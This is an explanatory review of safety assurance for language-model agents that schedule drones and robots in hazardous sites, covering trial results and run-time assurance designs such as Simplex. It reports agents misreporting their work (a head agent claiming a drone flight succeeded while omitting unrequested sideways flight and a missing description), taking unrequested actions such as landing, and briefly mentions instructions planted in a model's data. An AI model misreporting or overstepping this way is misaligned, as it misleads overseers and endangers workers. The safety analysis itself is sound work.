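# Safety assurance for language-model agents that schedule drones and robots in hazardous inspection and maintenance

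## How a language model schedules drones and robots

Power plants, electrical substations, refineries and chemical works need regular inspection and repair, which brings people close to high voltage, heat, toxic gas or moving machinery. Operators increasingly send machines instead. Drones carry thermal cameras over the equipment, four-legged robots walk a fixed route and read the gauges, wheeled robots carry tools, and robot arms, mostly still in laboratories, open cabinets and turn switches. A *scheduling agent* is a language model, together with the software around it, that tells each machine what to do and in what order. It splits an instruction written in ordinary words into tasks and assigns them to drones and robots.

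Danger is the first reason to automate inspection and maintenance. *A Hierarchical Agentic Framework for Autonomous Drone-Based Visual Inspection* (Herron, Lee and colleagues at Hitachi America, 2025) points out that human limits also restrict how often and how thoroughly anyone can inspect a chemical plant or a power facility by hand. Drones only partly solve this. They need either a skilled pilot or a pre-programmed path, which does not adapt, and one person supervising several drones at once soon has too much to watch. *A Hierarchical LLM-Based Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Orchestration* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that maintenance at power plants and substations requires more physical abilities than any single robot has, so several different machines have to work in sequence and wait for one another.

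*Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026) formally describes what the agent schedules, although its setting is a construction site. Each robot has a set of skills, a payload capacity, a battery level, a location and any cargo it is carrying. The site has labelled locations and no-go zones. Robots can form groups, which combine their members' skills. For a hazardous site, the description would also include the electrical state of the equipment, the permits that allow work on it and the locations of people.

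### Auctions, solvers and what a language model adds

Engineers worked on this problem, which they call multi-robot task allocation, long before language models existed. One standard method is the auction. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the Contract Net Protocol as a typical arrangement in older industrial systems. In this protocol, a coordinating program announces a task, each machine's software returns a bid based on the resources it would need, and the coordinator awards the task to the best bidder. Auctions are fast and cope well with the loss of a robot, but assigning tasks one at a time can produce a poor overall result. Suppose robots A and B can take one task each. A needs 2 minutes for the first task and 3 for the second, while B needs 3 and 9. If the first task is auctioned first, A wins it and B has to take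 the second, so the two tasks take 11 minutes in total, compared with 6 for the opposite assignment.

Mathematical optimisation avoids this by considering all assignments together. In mixed-integer linear programming, the engineer defines a variable xᵢⱼ that equals 1 if robot *i* does task *j* and 0 otherwise, and sets cᵢⱼ to the time or energy that assignment would take. A solver then minimises the sum of cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ over all pairs, subject to constraints such as "each task has exactly one robot" or "no robot exceeds its battery capacity".

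Lee and colleagues credit both methods with mathematical guarantees, but object that they often assume independent tasks and struggle with prerequisites, such as fetching a voltage meter before measuring a switchboard. This slightly overstates the solvers' problem, since a constraint that task 5 may start only after task 4 has ended takes one line. The main difficulty is that an engineer has to know the line is needed and write it, for every kind of job and again whenever the equipment changes. *KGLAMP* (2026), a planning system for mixed robot teams, makes the same criticism of planners that use PDDL, a formal language in which people list every action with its preconditions and effects, because somebody has to build these models by hand.

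A language model can accept free-form instructions and supply prerequisites that nobody coded, because its training text includes manuals, procedures and accounts of similar work. However, it can also return a fluent plan that lacks a crucial step, whereas a solver with correct constraints never returns a plan that breaks one of them. *KGLAMP* adds that language-model planners often ignore the differences between robots. Henkel and colleagues compared 88 publications on agents built on large general-purpose models with an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents. The newer agents were ahead by 37 percentage points in interaction with people and 35 in dealing with uncertainty, but 39 points behind in negotiation, which auctions depend on. Henkel and colleagues suggest that the two kinds may complement each other. For instance, a designer can have the model write out the tasks and their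 order and leave the assignment to a solver.

### A substation as the running example

Consider an outdoor substation with a drone, a wheeled robot and a two-armed robot. A technician suspects a bad connection in panel 7 and types: "Panel 7 has been running hot. Get a thermal image, then check that it is dead and earth it." To earth a panel is to close a switch that ties its conductors to the ground, so that nobody working on them later can receive a shock. Closing that switch on live conductors causes a short circuit and possibly an explosion of hot gas and metal. A sensible *task plan*, the ordered list of tasks in which each entry names a device, a skill and a target, might look like this:

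| | Device | Skill | Target | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone | Take thermal image | Panel 7 and its cable connections | The panel is still carrying current |
| 2 | Wheeled robot | Fetch and deliver | Voltage tester | The tester is in the store |
| 3 | Two-armed robot | Open door | Panel 7 | The control room has cut the supply to the panel |
| 4 | Two-armed robot | Measure voltage | Conductors in panel 7 | The tester has arrived and works |
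| 5 | Two-armed robot | Operate switch | Earthing switch in panel 7 | The measurement shows no voltage |

The technician typed almost none of the right-hand column. The image has to be taken before the control room cuts the supply, because a bad connection heats up only under load. The tester has to be tried on a known live source, because a broken tester shows zero even on a live circuit. A language model may well add these conditions unprompted, but it may just as easily leave one out. The plan also doesn't mention that a worker may walk into the bay at any moment.

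### From the sentence to the motor

Published systems differ in detail, but most have the same layers. The first is the instruction, and the second is the *site model*, the stored description of places, equipment, connections and states that the agent and its checkers consult. Lee and colleagues write theirs as M = {E, R, P}. E is the set of objects, such as a circuit breaker; R holds the relations between them, such as which rooms are adjacent; and P holds policies on which kinds of robot may do which kinds of work, such as one that reserves voltage measurement for robots with two coordinated arms. They store the model as structured text, so that a query for "electrical room" returns the objects, connections and policies together.

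The language model generates the task plan T = f(C, M, A) from the command C, the site model M and the set of available robots A. Lee and colleagues have the model write out its reasoning step by step before it produces the task list. Herron and colleagues divide the job between a head agent and one worker agent per drone. The head agent writes a plan and an expected outcome for each drone, and each worker agent acts and then compares the result with the expected outcome. *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* uses one language model to generate the schedule and another to supervise it.

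The next step is to assign each task to a robot. Each task *t* has requirements Req(*t*), such as reach, payload or a way of moving, and in Lee and colleagues' scheme a robot *a* qualifies only if its skills cover them all: S(*a*) ⊇ Req(*t*). The drone cannot receive task 4 because it has no arms. If no robot qualifies, the procedure stops and reports a failure. This test shows that a robot is able to do a job, but not that the job is safe to do now, so a plan that passes may be only a *feasible plan*, one that would reach its goal whether or not it causes harm on the way. It is also unclear what applies the test, because Lee and colleagues call the policies a deterministic filter but also describe the choice of robot and skill as driven by the language model. If the model itself works out the requirements, the filter will use any that it gets wrong by misreading the task.

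The result is a triple of robot, skill and target. A *skill* is a ready-made action that a device can perform, and it can work very differently from one robot to another. For example, "move" starts a wheel controller on one robot and a walking controller on another. Restricting the agent to a fixed list of skills limits what it can do wrong, but its behaviour also depends on how the skills are described. When engineers at the robot maker Boston Dynamics connected a Google model to Spot, the company's four-legged robot, a tool described simply as "take a picture" did not produce the behaviour they wanted, according to Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*. They had to add details to the description, including that the front cameras sit too low to show the top of a raised surface.

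The low-level controller sits below the skill and turns "open door" into joint movements without the language model. Lee and colleagues train the arms' controller on human demonstrations and call it deterministic. This makes its movements repeatable, but it can also repeat a mistake it has learned. They place their runtime protections at this level too. A laser scanner triggers an emergency stop when an obstacle comes too close to a wheeled base, and fixed limits cap the force of the arms. Such protections form a *safety layer*, which is software or hardware that can refuse or interrupt a command independently of the language model.

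Each skill then reports success or failure to the agent, which writes the report into the site model and, after a failure, plans again from the new state. Herron and colleagues cap the number of rounds that a drone's agent may take, but the loop that Lee and colleagues publish has no cap. A language model is most useful when it re-plans, but re-planning also needs watching. If the drawer with the voltage tester jams, for example, the revised plan might send the wheeled robot to another store, or it might skip the voltage measurement and go on to the switch. The system can also choose *deferral*, asking a person for information or approval before it goes on.

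### Hazard, safety function, safe state, safety case

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the conductors in panel 7, the drone's rotors or the moving arms. The risk it poses depends on who is near it, so a worker who enters the bay changes the risk of every remaining task even though the equipment is the same.

A *safety function* is a function whose failure would directly raise the risk of harm. Examples include the emergency stop and an interlock that physically blocks the earthing switch while the conductors are live. Functional-safety standards specify how reliable such functions must be. Verifying that the panel is dead is also a safety function, unlike taking the thermal image. The example is difficult because a robot does this verification on commands from a language model.

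A *safe state* is a condition in which a device can remain without causing harm. It depends on the device and the situation. The wheeled robot can usually stop where it is, unless it would block an escape route. The drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts. The two-armed robot may be safest freezing or withdrawing, depending on whether it is holding a probe against a terminal. A *fallback* is the prepared action that takes a device to its safe state after a failure.

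A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use at a stated place. The place matters because a robot maker cannot know every site. Boston Dynamics' *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2023, revised late 2025) classify the robot's arm as partly completed machinery for European and British buyers. Those buyers must assess the arm's conformity for their intended application themselves before they put it into service.

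### What is on sale in late 2026

Announcements about "agentic" inspection often don't distinguish between three uses of a language model. The first is analysing inspection data, for example by reading a gauge in a photograph. The second is proposing or issuing work orders, which tell a maintenance department what to do. The third is commanding devices, and only a model used this way is a scheduling agent in the full sense. The same product may combine all three, but an error in the first can cause harm when a person believes a wrong reading, in the second when a crew is sent to the wrong job, and in the third through the movement of a machine.

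Boston Dynamics sells AIVI-Learning, a product that analyses inspection images from its Spot robots. On 14 April 2026 the company announced that it was integrating Google's Gemini models into the product (The Robot Report, *Boston Dynamics and Google Deepmind are using Gemini to make Spot smarter*, 2026). The terms of sale warn buyers that the output of the product's vision-language model may be wrong and that they should verify it independently before basing decisions on it. In November, Boston Dynamics (2026) and the chip maker GlobalFoundries announced that two Spots in Singapore had completed more than 90,000 inspections since April with a 99% mission success rate. This is the companies' own figure and covers routine inspections, which a robot can carry out on a recorded route without a language model to plan them. Inspection robots are also being built for more hazardous sites. *ANYbotics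 begins delivery of legged inspection robot built for explosive atmospheres* (Dotson, 2026) reported first deliveries in October.

Automated work orders are only beginning to reach the market. On 13 November 2025 the software company IFS (2025) and Boston Dynamics announced a joint system in which Spot's readings feed an AI agent that analyses them, makes decisions and triggers actions. In January, Automation World's *IFS and Boston Dynamics Combine Robotics with Agentic AI* (2026) described the two companies as still "working to combine" their technologies. Forrester's *IFS’s Industrial X Unleashed 2025*, an outside analyst's account of the launch event, found the demonstrations impressive but the road to autonomous workflows complex. In the November announcement, an executive of the New England utility Eversource said he looked forward to routine substation inspections, and he expected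 the software to dispatch crews of people. Boston Dynamics' *From AI Insights to Autonomous Action with Spot and Orbit 5.2* (2026), a notice for an August webinar, promised that a coming release would include work-order automation and AI-driven workflows that "deploy Spot" where it is needed. Those workflows would command a robot, though only to go and look at something. None of these announcements gives results from a working site. They are also hard to reconcile with the warning in the terms of sale, because a system that goes from image to action without stopping still needs independent verification.

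The use of language models to command mixed teams of drones and robots for physical maintenance is still at the research stage. The trial in which a Google model directed Spot took place in a living room, with shoes and soda cans, and Boston Dynamics calls it "still an experimental step and not a hardened application". *RAGLRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that operates power switchgear from plans generated by a language model. *A LLM-informed multi-agent AI system for drone-based visual inspection for infrastructure* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone system of five cooperating agents that was tested in simulation and in the laboratory. Henkel and colleagues found a similar pattern across industry. Of the 88 publications they reviewed, 75% describe systems at technology readiness levels 4 to 6, which run from laboratory validation to demonstration in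 a relevant environment. Only 9.1% offer evidence oriented to deployment, and planning and scheduling are among the less common purposes. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judged in October that industrial applications were still at an early stage and often relied on predefined workflows.

### Five places to rest the safety claim

No one who works on these systems proposes letting a language model's output operate a switch directly, but they disagree about what safeguards to put in between. One view treats the model as an untrusted source of commands and relies on limits enforced below it, such as force limits, interlocks and *geofences*, which are boundaries that a drone or robot may not cross. These limits hold whatever the model generates, but a scanner that stops a robot before it hits a person will not stop it from operating the wrong switch. A second view therefore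 calls for a *plan checker*, a program that tests the task plan against written rules before anything moves. One such rule might be that no robot touches the earthing switch until a measurement has shown no voltage. However, rules cover only what somebody thought to write down. A third view is that more capable models will make fewer planning errors, including errors that the rules don't cover. A fourth is that a person must keep the authority to approve, refuse and stop actions. A fifth follows the way engineers already certify dangerous machinery and would keep the language model out of safety functions altogether.

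Most real systems combine several of these, and a designer can adopt all five. A safety case still has to state which part of the system prevents the accident when the plan is wrong, and give evidence that this part works. The five views differ on which layer a safety case may rely on for this.

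## What trials of these agents have measured

How much a safety case can rely on the language model depends partly on how often the model's plans are correct. Two studies give enough detail to trace a command from its original wording to its result. Lee and colleagues ran real robots in a mock-up of a power plant, and Herron and colleagues simulated two inspection drones. Both mainly counted how many tasks were completed, rather than how many were completed safely.

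### Robots in a mock-up power plant

Safety rules and the risk from high voltage rule out robot experiments in working power plants, so Lee and colleagues built a mock-up on one floor of a building. It had rooms laid out like those of an energy facility, a full-scale electrical distribution panel and a storage unit with nine drawers. A wheeled robot drove between rooms, a single arm opened the drawers, and a two-armed robot worked on the panel. The fleet included no drone, and the paper does not report whether the panel was live.

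The researchers built the site model by scanning the floor with a laser and turning the map into a graph of numbered places. The circuit breaker room, for example, is node 43. One policy reserves voltage measurement for two-armed robots, another allows only robots of suitable size and agility into the electrical room's narrow corridors, and a third assigns tasks involving drawers and tools to the single-armed robot.

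The software gives each task in turn to a robot with the skills the task requires, and after a failure it has the language model write a new plan. This should let the system recover from a jammed drawer, but in the planning test Lee and colleagues scored the plans without running them, so their results include no recovery rate. They describe the planner as open-loop, meaning that it gets no feedback from the physical world.

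The planning test had 60 commands, 15 in each of four classes. *Atomic* commands name an explicit target. *Coordinated* commands need several robots in turn. *Abstract* commands require the model to infer the place or the goal, for instance from a mention of an arc-flash warning sign. *Strategic* commands need a chain of unstated steps, such as fetching a voltage tester before going to the electrical room. Domain experts verified a reference plan for every command, and the model's plan passed only if it matched. Every robot, place and skill had to exist in the site model, and no intermediate step could be missing. Grading this way requires no subjective judgment, but it fails workable plans that differ from the reference. It also cannot detect hazards that the experts overlooked in the reference plan.

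GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, did best of the four models, planning 55 of the 60 commands (91.7%) correctly. It got all the atomic and coordinated commands right, which make up half of the test, but only 11 of the 15 strategic commands (73.3%). The job at panel 7 is a strategic command, so the 73.3% is more relevant to it. The smaller models did worse. Qwen 2.5, with 14 billion parameters, planned 53.3% of the strategic commands correctly, and Gemma 2, with 9 billion, a third of them. Llama 3, with 8 billion, scored 58.3% across all classes.

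Lee and colleagues also tested whether the form of the site data matters by giving the language models the same facts as either a structured site model or prose. GPT-OSS produced 55 correct plans with the structured data and 51 with prose, and its correct strategic plans fell from 11 to 8. Llama 3 scored the same with both. Together, the two larger models made 13 errors in 120 queries with structured data and 20 with prose. The counts by type in this table were calculated from the published percentages, and the examples apply those types to the substation.

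| Type of error | Example at the substation | Errors with prose | Errors with structured data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool, robot or place | Fetch the tester from a store that does not exist | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong connection between places | Drive straight from one bay to another through a fence | 7 | 4 |
| Broken operating rule or endless loop | Give the voltage measurement to the drone, or keep returning to the same bay | 6 | 4 |

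All three types of error became rarer, but each by only two or three errors. An invented store will usually cause a delay, because a robot cannot drive to a place that its map does not contain, whereas a broken operating rule can cause an accident. The third type combines such violations with harmless loops in which the planner repeats a valid action. Lee and colleagues write that the structured policies prevented skipped safety steps "in most cases", but they do not give the number of exceptions, which a safety case would need more than any number in the table.

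Better site data can also change the kind of errors that remain. In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) gave a planner lists of the skills, places and rules for a simulated drone and rover and for a real humanoid and four-legged robot. The planner invented fewer actions, but more than 20% of the commands sent to the robots were still invalid. Some errors also became harder to spot, because the planner replaced an impossible action with a plausible wrong one. For example, if a technician typed "panel 17" at a site with twelve panels, a planner without the lists might name a target that no robot recognises, while a planner with them might pick panel 7.

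Leaving data out causes cruder errors. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) tested language models, including GPT-OSS, on planning for underwater vehicles. When the researchers removed the stored list of mission requirements, every model could rate a mission as fully possible for a vehicle that lacked the necessary arm.

### One job from start to finish

Lee and colleagues tested the physical skills separately from the planning and from each other:

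| Skill | Trials | Success rate | Reported cause of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right drawer | 50 | 92% | The drawer stuck and the gripper slipped |
| Drive to within 10 cm of the target | 100 | 98% | None given |
| Open the panel door | 20 | 100% | No failures |
| Measure voltage | 20 | 90% | The probe tip narrowly missed the contact |
| Switch off | 20 | 80% | The grip slipped or the switch did not turn fully |

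A trial at the panel passed only if the robot avoided collisions and stayed within its torque limits, so these figures partly measure safety. The drawer test, called "retrieval", measured only whether the robot opened the drawer wide enough to reach the tester. The paper gives no success rate for picking up the tester or handing it over. The three panel tasks averaged 90% success, and the paper concludes from this that the robot can effectively replace human operators in high-voltage environments, but sixty attempts at a mock-up panel are weak evidence for that conclusion.

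The paper never states how often a whole job succeeds from the command to the last switch. A rough figure for one strategic job comes from multiplying the stages, namely the plan, the drawer, the drive, the voltage measurement and the switch. The door adds a factor of 1:

0.733 × 0.92 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.48

This 48% is calculated from the published rates, not measured. The calculation omits the wheeled robot's separate 95% score for matching a phrase to the right place because the planning score already covers that choice. It assumes that the stages fail independently and that no robot retries after a failure. Without independence, the same rates would allow anything from 33%, if no two stages fail in the same run, to 73%, if every physical failure occurs in a run whose plan was already wrong.

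Retries would help about as much as better planning. A flawless planner would raise the success rate from 48% to 65%. Allowing one retry of each physical stage, with the same chance of success as the first attempt, would raise it to 69%, and doing both would raise it to 94%. But a system can only retry a failure that it detects. The two-armed robot used its cameras to check whether the switch had turned and kept correcting if it had not, although this did not always work. The arm at the drawers had no such feedback, so it could not detect that its grip was slipping.

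*Stop to Decide* (2026) tested a whole job, but with a four-legged robot controlled by a fixed program instead of a language model. The robot ran a complete inspection-style course 20 times, and 18 runs succeeded. One run failed because the robot was late to find its guide line again, and the other because it drifted and an operator had to step in. The job involved no work on equipment.

*HospitalBench* (2026) tested much newer models on chains of tasks, although its chores come from hospitals. Each chore has five consecutive sub-tasks, with guidance on the first. All 15 runs passed the first sub-task, 8 passed the second, 4 passed the third, and 2 completed all five. Claude Opus 5.5 completed none of its five chores, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra completed one each. Each model tried each chore only once, so the results do not rank the models, but they show how quickly failures accumulate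 over a chain.

### Two simulated inspection drones

Herron and colleagues compared three ways for an agent to use its model between actions. In the full version, the head agent writes the plans, then each drone's agent repeats a three-step loop. In the *reason* step, the model reads the plan, the drone's position and the history, and proposes one action. In the *act* step, it turns the proposal into a function call, such as "move forward 4 m". In the *evaluate* step, it compares the new state with the plan, writes advice for the next round and sets a flag that continues or ends the loop. The second version omitted the evaluate step, and the third went straight to the action.

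The eight easy tasks consist of one or two commands for each drone, such as taking off. The five medium tasks spell out longer sequences, such as flying a square. The three hard tasks resemble real inspection, for instance flying to a pressure gauge and reporting its status. The researchers gave a point for each correct function call, or for each completed part of a hard task, and stopped counting at the first wrong call. Nearly every version earned 13 or 14 of the 14 points on the easy tasks. The other scores varied much more:

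| Model | Medium, full loop (of 36) | Medium, no evaluation | Medium, action only | Hard, full loop (of 13) | Hard, no evaluation | Hard, action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 13 | 18 | 21 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 30 | 30 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 34 | 29 | 33 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| o3 | 34 | 32 | 32 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

The combination of o3 with the full loop scored highest, with 90.5% of all points, but it earned only 10 of 13 (77%) on the hard tasks. Easy tasks raised the average, much as easy commands did in the mock-up plant. There were only three hard tasks, and scoring stopped at the first mistake, so an agent could lose several points through one early error.

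On medium tasks, the full loop was the best method for the three stronger models but the worst for GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model, which did better when it simply acted. Herron and colleagues conclude that an evaluation step helps only if the model is good enough at evaluating.

The step can backfire, as it did in one of the failed runs with GPT-4.1 nano. The command was to fly drone 1 forward 4 m, take a picture and describe it. In the simulator, forward means along the *y*-axis, so the drone should have flown from (0, 0) to (0, 4), but the plan gave the target as (4, 0).

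1. The drone took off and rose to 1 m. The evaluation approved.
2. It moved forward 4 m to (0, 4), which was exactly where the user wanted it. The evaluation compared this with the false target and advised a further 4 m to the right.
3. The drone moved right to (4, 4), which matched neither the command nor the plan. The evaluation nevertheless accepted the position as the target.
4. The drone took a picture. The evaluation marked the task as complete, although no description existed.

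The head agent then reported that the drone had moved forward 4 m and taken a picture. The report left out the sideways flight and the missing description, so a technician reading it would have had no reason to doubt the photograph. The 4 m of unrequested flight could also have been dangerous next to live conductors.

Herron and colleagues attribute the wrong coordinate to the weak model, but their prompts may have contributed. In the head agent's prompt, a worked example has moving forward 5 m lead to (5, 0), along the *x*-axis. The example in the drone agent's prompt treats forward as the *y*-axis. In the published run with o4-mini, the model completed the same command despite this contradiction. If the prompts did contribute to the error, the stronger model compensated for a fault in the software, and that fault would remain until another model or command exposed it.

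The researchers sorted the failures into three types. In the most varied type, the agent makes a wrong or repeated call. One drone was told to turn around, take a picture and land. It took the picture, landed, and only then turned and took another. In *early stopping*, the agent ends the task too soon. One drone flew correctly to the pressure gauge and photographed it, but never read it. In a *head agent failure*, the plan is at fault. In one case, the head agent reported a working drone as unavailable, so nothing happened. Only four tasks in all the experiments failed this way. The evaluation step reduced wrong calls but did not change early stopping, which the researchers attribute to the models themselves.

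The most successful model, o3, was also the slowest. With the full loop, it averaged 18 seconds for an easy task, 31 for a medium one and 36 for a hard one, while GPT-4.1 nano took 4 to 6 seconds. Dropping the evaluation step saved little or no time. These figures cover only planning and function calls, because flight takes no time in the simulation. An agent that takes half a minute to decide can schedule an inspection, but it is too slow to stop a drone when somebody walks into the bay.

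Every correctly specified call also succeeded in the simulator, so no gust, sensor error or lost message could make a run fail. The researchers flew two real drones in a mock industrial setting with a picture of a gauge, but reported no success rate. They found the real conditions considerably harder than the simulation and attributed this to the models' difficulty turning a goal into precise movements.

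### Trials with models from 2026

Newer models have surpassed every model in these two studies. The mock-up plant study used models from 2024 and 2025, and the drone simulation used models from 2025. The later trials do not repeat the panel work, so their results can't be used to estimate how much a current model would raise the 48%, but they do show which difficulties have persisted.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the drone simulation. In its hardest task, drones must read the numbers on three red signs, and one drone must then fly into the corridor marked with the sum. A commander model gives each drone's agent a written order and revises the orders as reports come in. With four simulated drones, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded as commanders in 8 of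 10 attempts, and no other model succeeded more than 4 times.

Splitting the work between a commander and separate drone agents helped considerably. Across all difficulty levels, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 93% of missions as a commander but in only 50% when it steered all four drones itself. When one model steered all the drones, a single slow call had to produce every drone's next move, and the large models could move the fleet only about 8 times a minute, compared with 29 times a minute with separate agents.

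Park and colleagues repeated the hardest task with two real drones and six flights per commander. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in five flights, Claude Opus 5 in three and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B in one. Five of the nine failures happened because the drones did not find or read signs, so the commander never received the information on them. Three came from misread numbers or wrong sums, and in the last, the answer was right but a drone did not reach the corridor.

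Delay affected real flights more than simulated ones. When Gemini 3.7 Flash controlled a single real drone, it reached a stationary target in 9 of 10 flights but a moving target in none of 10, compared with about half in simulation. The video and command links add a delay to every step, so the target has moved away by the time the model responds. Hazardous sites also have moving targets, including people and vehicles.

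Coordination also remains difficult. *MultiUAV-Plat* (2026) tested two recent models, Doubao 2 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,500 simulated drone tasks. Depending on the model and the agent software around it, they passed 79% to 98% of basic operations but only 17% to 54% of tasks that required several drones to coordinate. More elaborate agent software raised Doubao's coordination score from 17% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 48% to 54%. Doubao, the lower-scoring model, gained more from the added structure, the opposite of what happened to GPT-4.1 nano, so extra structure does not always hurt a weaker model.

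Narrower missions give much better figures. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a group of drones working from a single instruction found the incident it was searching for in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions, with three different models. In the trials reported in *Harness Robotic OS* (2026), a four-legged patrol robot reached every point on its route and detected 95% of blocked fire routes and 85% of damaged public facilities. The same paper reports an overall missed-detection rate below 5%, which is hard to reconcile with detection rates of 95% or less in every category unless the two figures measure different things.

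*Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments* (2025) reports 87% success in real-world outdoor experiments with a team much like the one at the substation: two wheeled robots, a Spot and a high-flying drone. A language model proposed subtasks, and the system checked that each was feasible before assigning it based on the robots' abilities. Those abilities included crossing terrain and perceiving objects, but not opening a panel or operating a switch.

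Agents also misjudge when a task is finished, as in the early-stopping failures. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 simulated tasks with arms, vehicles, drones and walking robots. The agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and only eight tasks were solved by both. Some agents moved an arm to the right position after losing the object it was supposed to hold, and others ended tasks before completing them. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48.4% of 157 planning tasks and 87 of 182 manipulation tasks. In eight tasks that required sitting on something, it came within 20 cm of the target four times but never sat.

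Both tests require more of the model than scheduling does, because a scheduling agent can leave the movements to trained skills. At least one of them, *RobotWorld*, is also easier than real operation in one respect, because the simulated world pauses while the model computes.

### Harmless failures and dangerous successes

A failed task may do no harm. If the drawer jams, nobody touches the panel, and a technician has to fetch the tester. If the plan names a store that does not exist, the wheeled robot stays where it is. A trial that counts these as failures understates how safe the agent is.

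An agent can complete its task and still do something dangerous, as the trials show in small ways. In the run that Herron and colleagues present as the successful counterpart to the failed one, o4-mini flew the drone forward, photographed the gauge and described it. It then landed the drone, which nobody had asked it to do. Landing was harmless on an empty simulated floor, but it might not be under a busbar or on an escape route.

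Park and colleagues count a drone mission as successful as soon as any drone correctly declares that it has arrived, regardless of how many wrong declarations came before. Several commanders also reached the right corridor by chance, without working out the correct sum. A wrong first guess only delays an inspection drone, but it can cause an accident when a robot is operating an earthing switch.

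Tests that score safety separately from task completion show a large gap between the two. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), only 48% to 81% of the completed plans were safe, even among models that completed more than 90% of the tasks.

A failed voltage measurement in the mock-up plant could delay the job or create a hazard, depending on how the agent treats a missing reading. In the failed trials, the probe usually missed the contact by a tiny distance and the sensor gave no valid reading. Lee and colleagues do not report how the agent would respond. If it stops and asks for help, a 10% failure rate means that one job in ten is late. If it takes the missing reading for zero volts, it will treat the panel as dead and go on to the earthing switch, and in one job in ten the robot may close that switch on live conductors.

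## The case for treating the model as an untrusted commander

A robot that mistakes a missing voltage reading for zero causes an accident only if nothing blocks its next command to the earthing switch. Some engineers therefore assume that any command may be wrong and enforce limits in components the model cannot alter, rather than trying to show that the model will interpret the meter correctly. An interlock that blocks the earthing switch while the conductors are live works whether the model misread the tester, invented a reading or obeyed an instruction an attacker hid in its data.

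The main argument for this view is that testing alone cannot practically show that a model's dangerous failures are rare enough. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports simulated drone flights in which four language models each passed all 40 trials with one type of autopilot. A model that fails 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing that. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a dangerous failure happens less than once in 100,000 jobs would take about 300,000 jobs without one. Testing would have to start again whenever the supplier changed the model, and one supplier withdrew a model during the simulated trials.

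A program that checks a target's coordinates against a boundary is easier to examine than the model because it is short, gives the same output for the same input, and stays the same when the model changes. But it only protects people if every command passes through it, the model cannot switch it off, and it reads its own sensors instead of relying on the model's description of the situation.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

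Control engineers faced the same difficulty with earlier software that was too complicated to verify. Their standard answer is the *Simplex architecture*, which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who used it in an aerospace context in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies it to drones. It works like this:

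1. A complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified, computes a command from the sensor data.
2. A simple backup controller, which engineers have tested exhaustively, computes its own command from the same data.
3. A monitor checks whether the machine is about to break a safety limit.
4. A switch sends the complex controller's command to the motors as long as the monitor finds no problem, and otherwise sends the backup's command.

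The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main controller is complex and highly optimised. A simpler secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary controller could handle.

The switching rule matters most. Engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of conditions from which the backup can still bring the machine to safety. The monitor has to switch at the edge of this region, because beyond it neither the backup nor the complex controller can do so. For a drone flying towards a fence, the edge is the last point at which it can still brake in time.

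Verifying the backup in advance can be difficult. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a second approach, which makes no assumptions about the backup and checks its results during operation. The system always keeps a trajectory that has passed the check and falls back on it if a new one fails. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such a scheme is safe even when nothing is known about how either controller works inside. In one of their case studies, it prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes produced unsafe commands. The method suits a scheduling agent well because the agent is an even more opaque controller.

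### The aviation practice

ASTM, a standards organisation, turned the idea into F3269, a practice for unmanned aircraft first published in 2017. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is the current edition. Aircraft makers traditionally gather evidence about each component before it flies. F3269 offers *run-time assurance* as an alternative for components that lack such evidence, including those that use machine learning. An unverified component may control the aircraft as long as verified components monitor it and can take over.

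F3269 adds an input manager to the Simplex parts. The input manager checks incoming data for impossible values and contradictions between sensors, and only data that passes reaches the monitor and the backup. F3269 also defines two boundaries. The outer boundary is the actual safety limit, and crossing it means that the protection has failed. The inner boundary is the threshold at which the monitor hands control to the backup. Between the two boundaries, the backup may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold and return control to the complex component, or it may keep control.

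The protection works only where a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can deal with it. ASTM writes the covered conditions as

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

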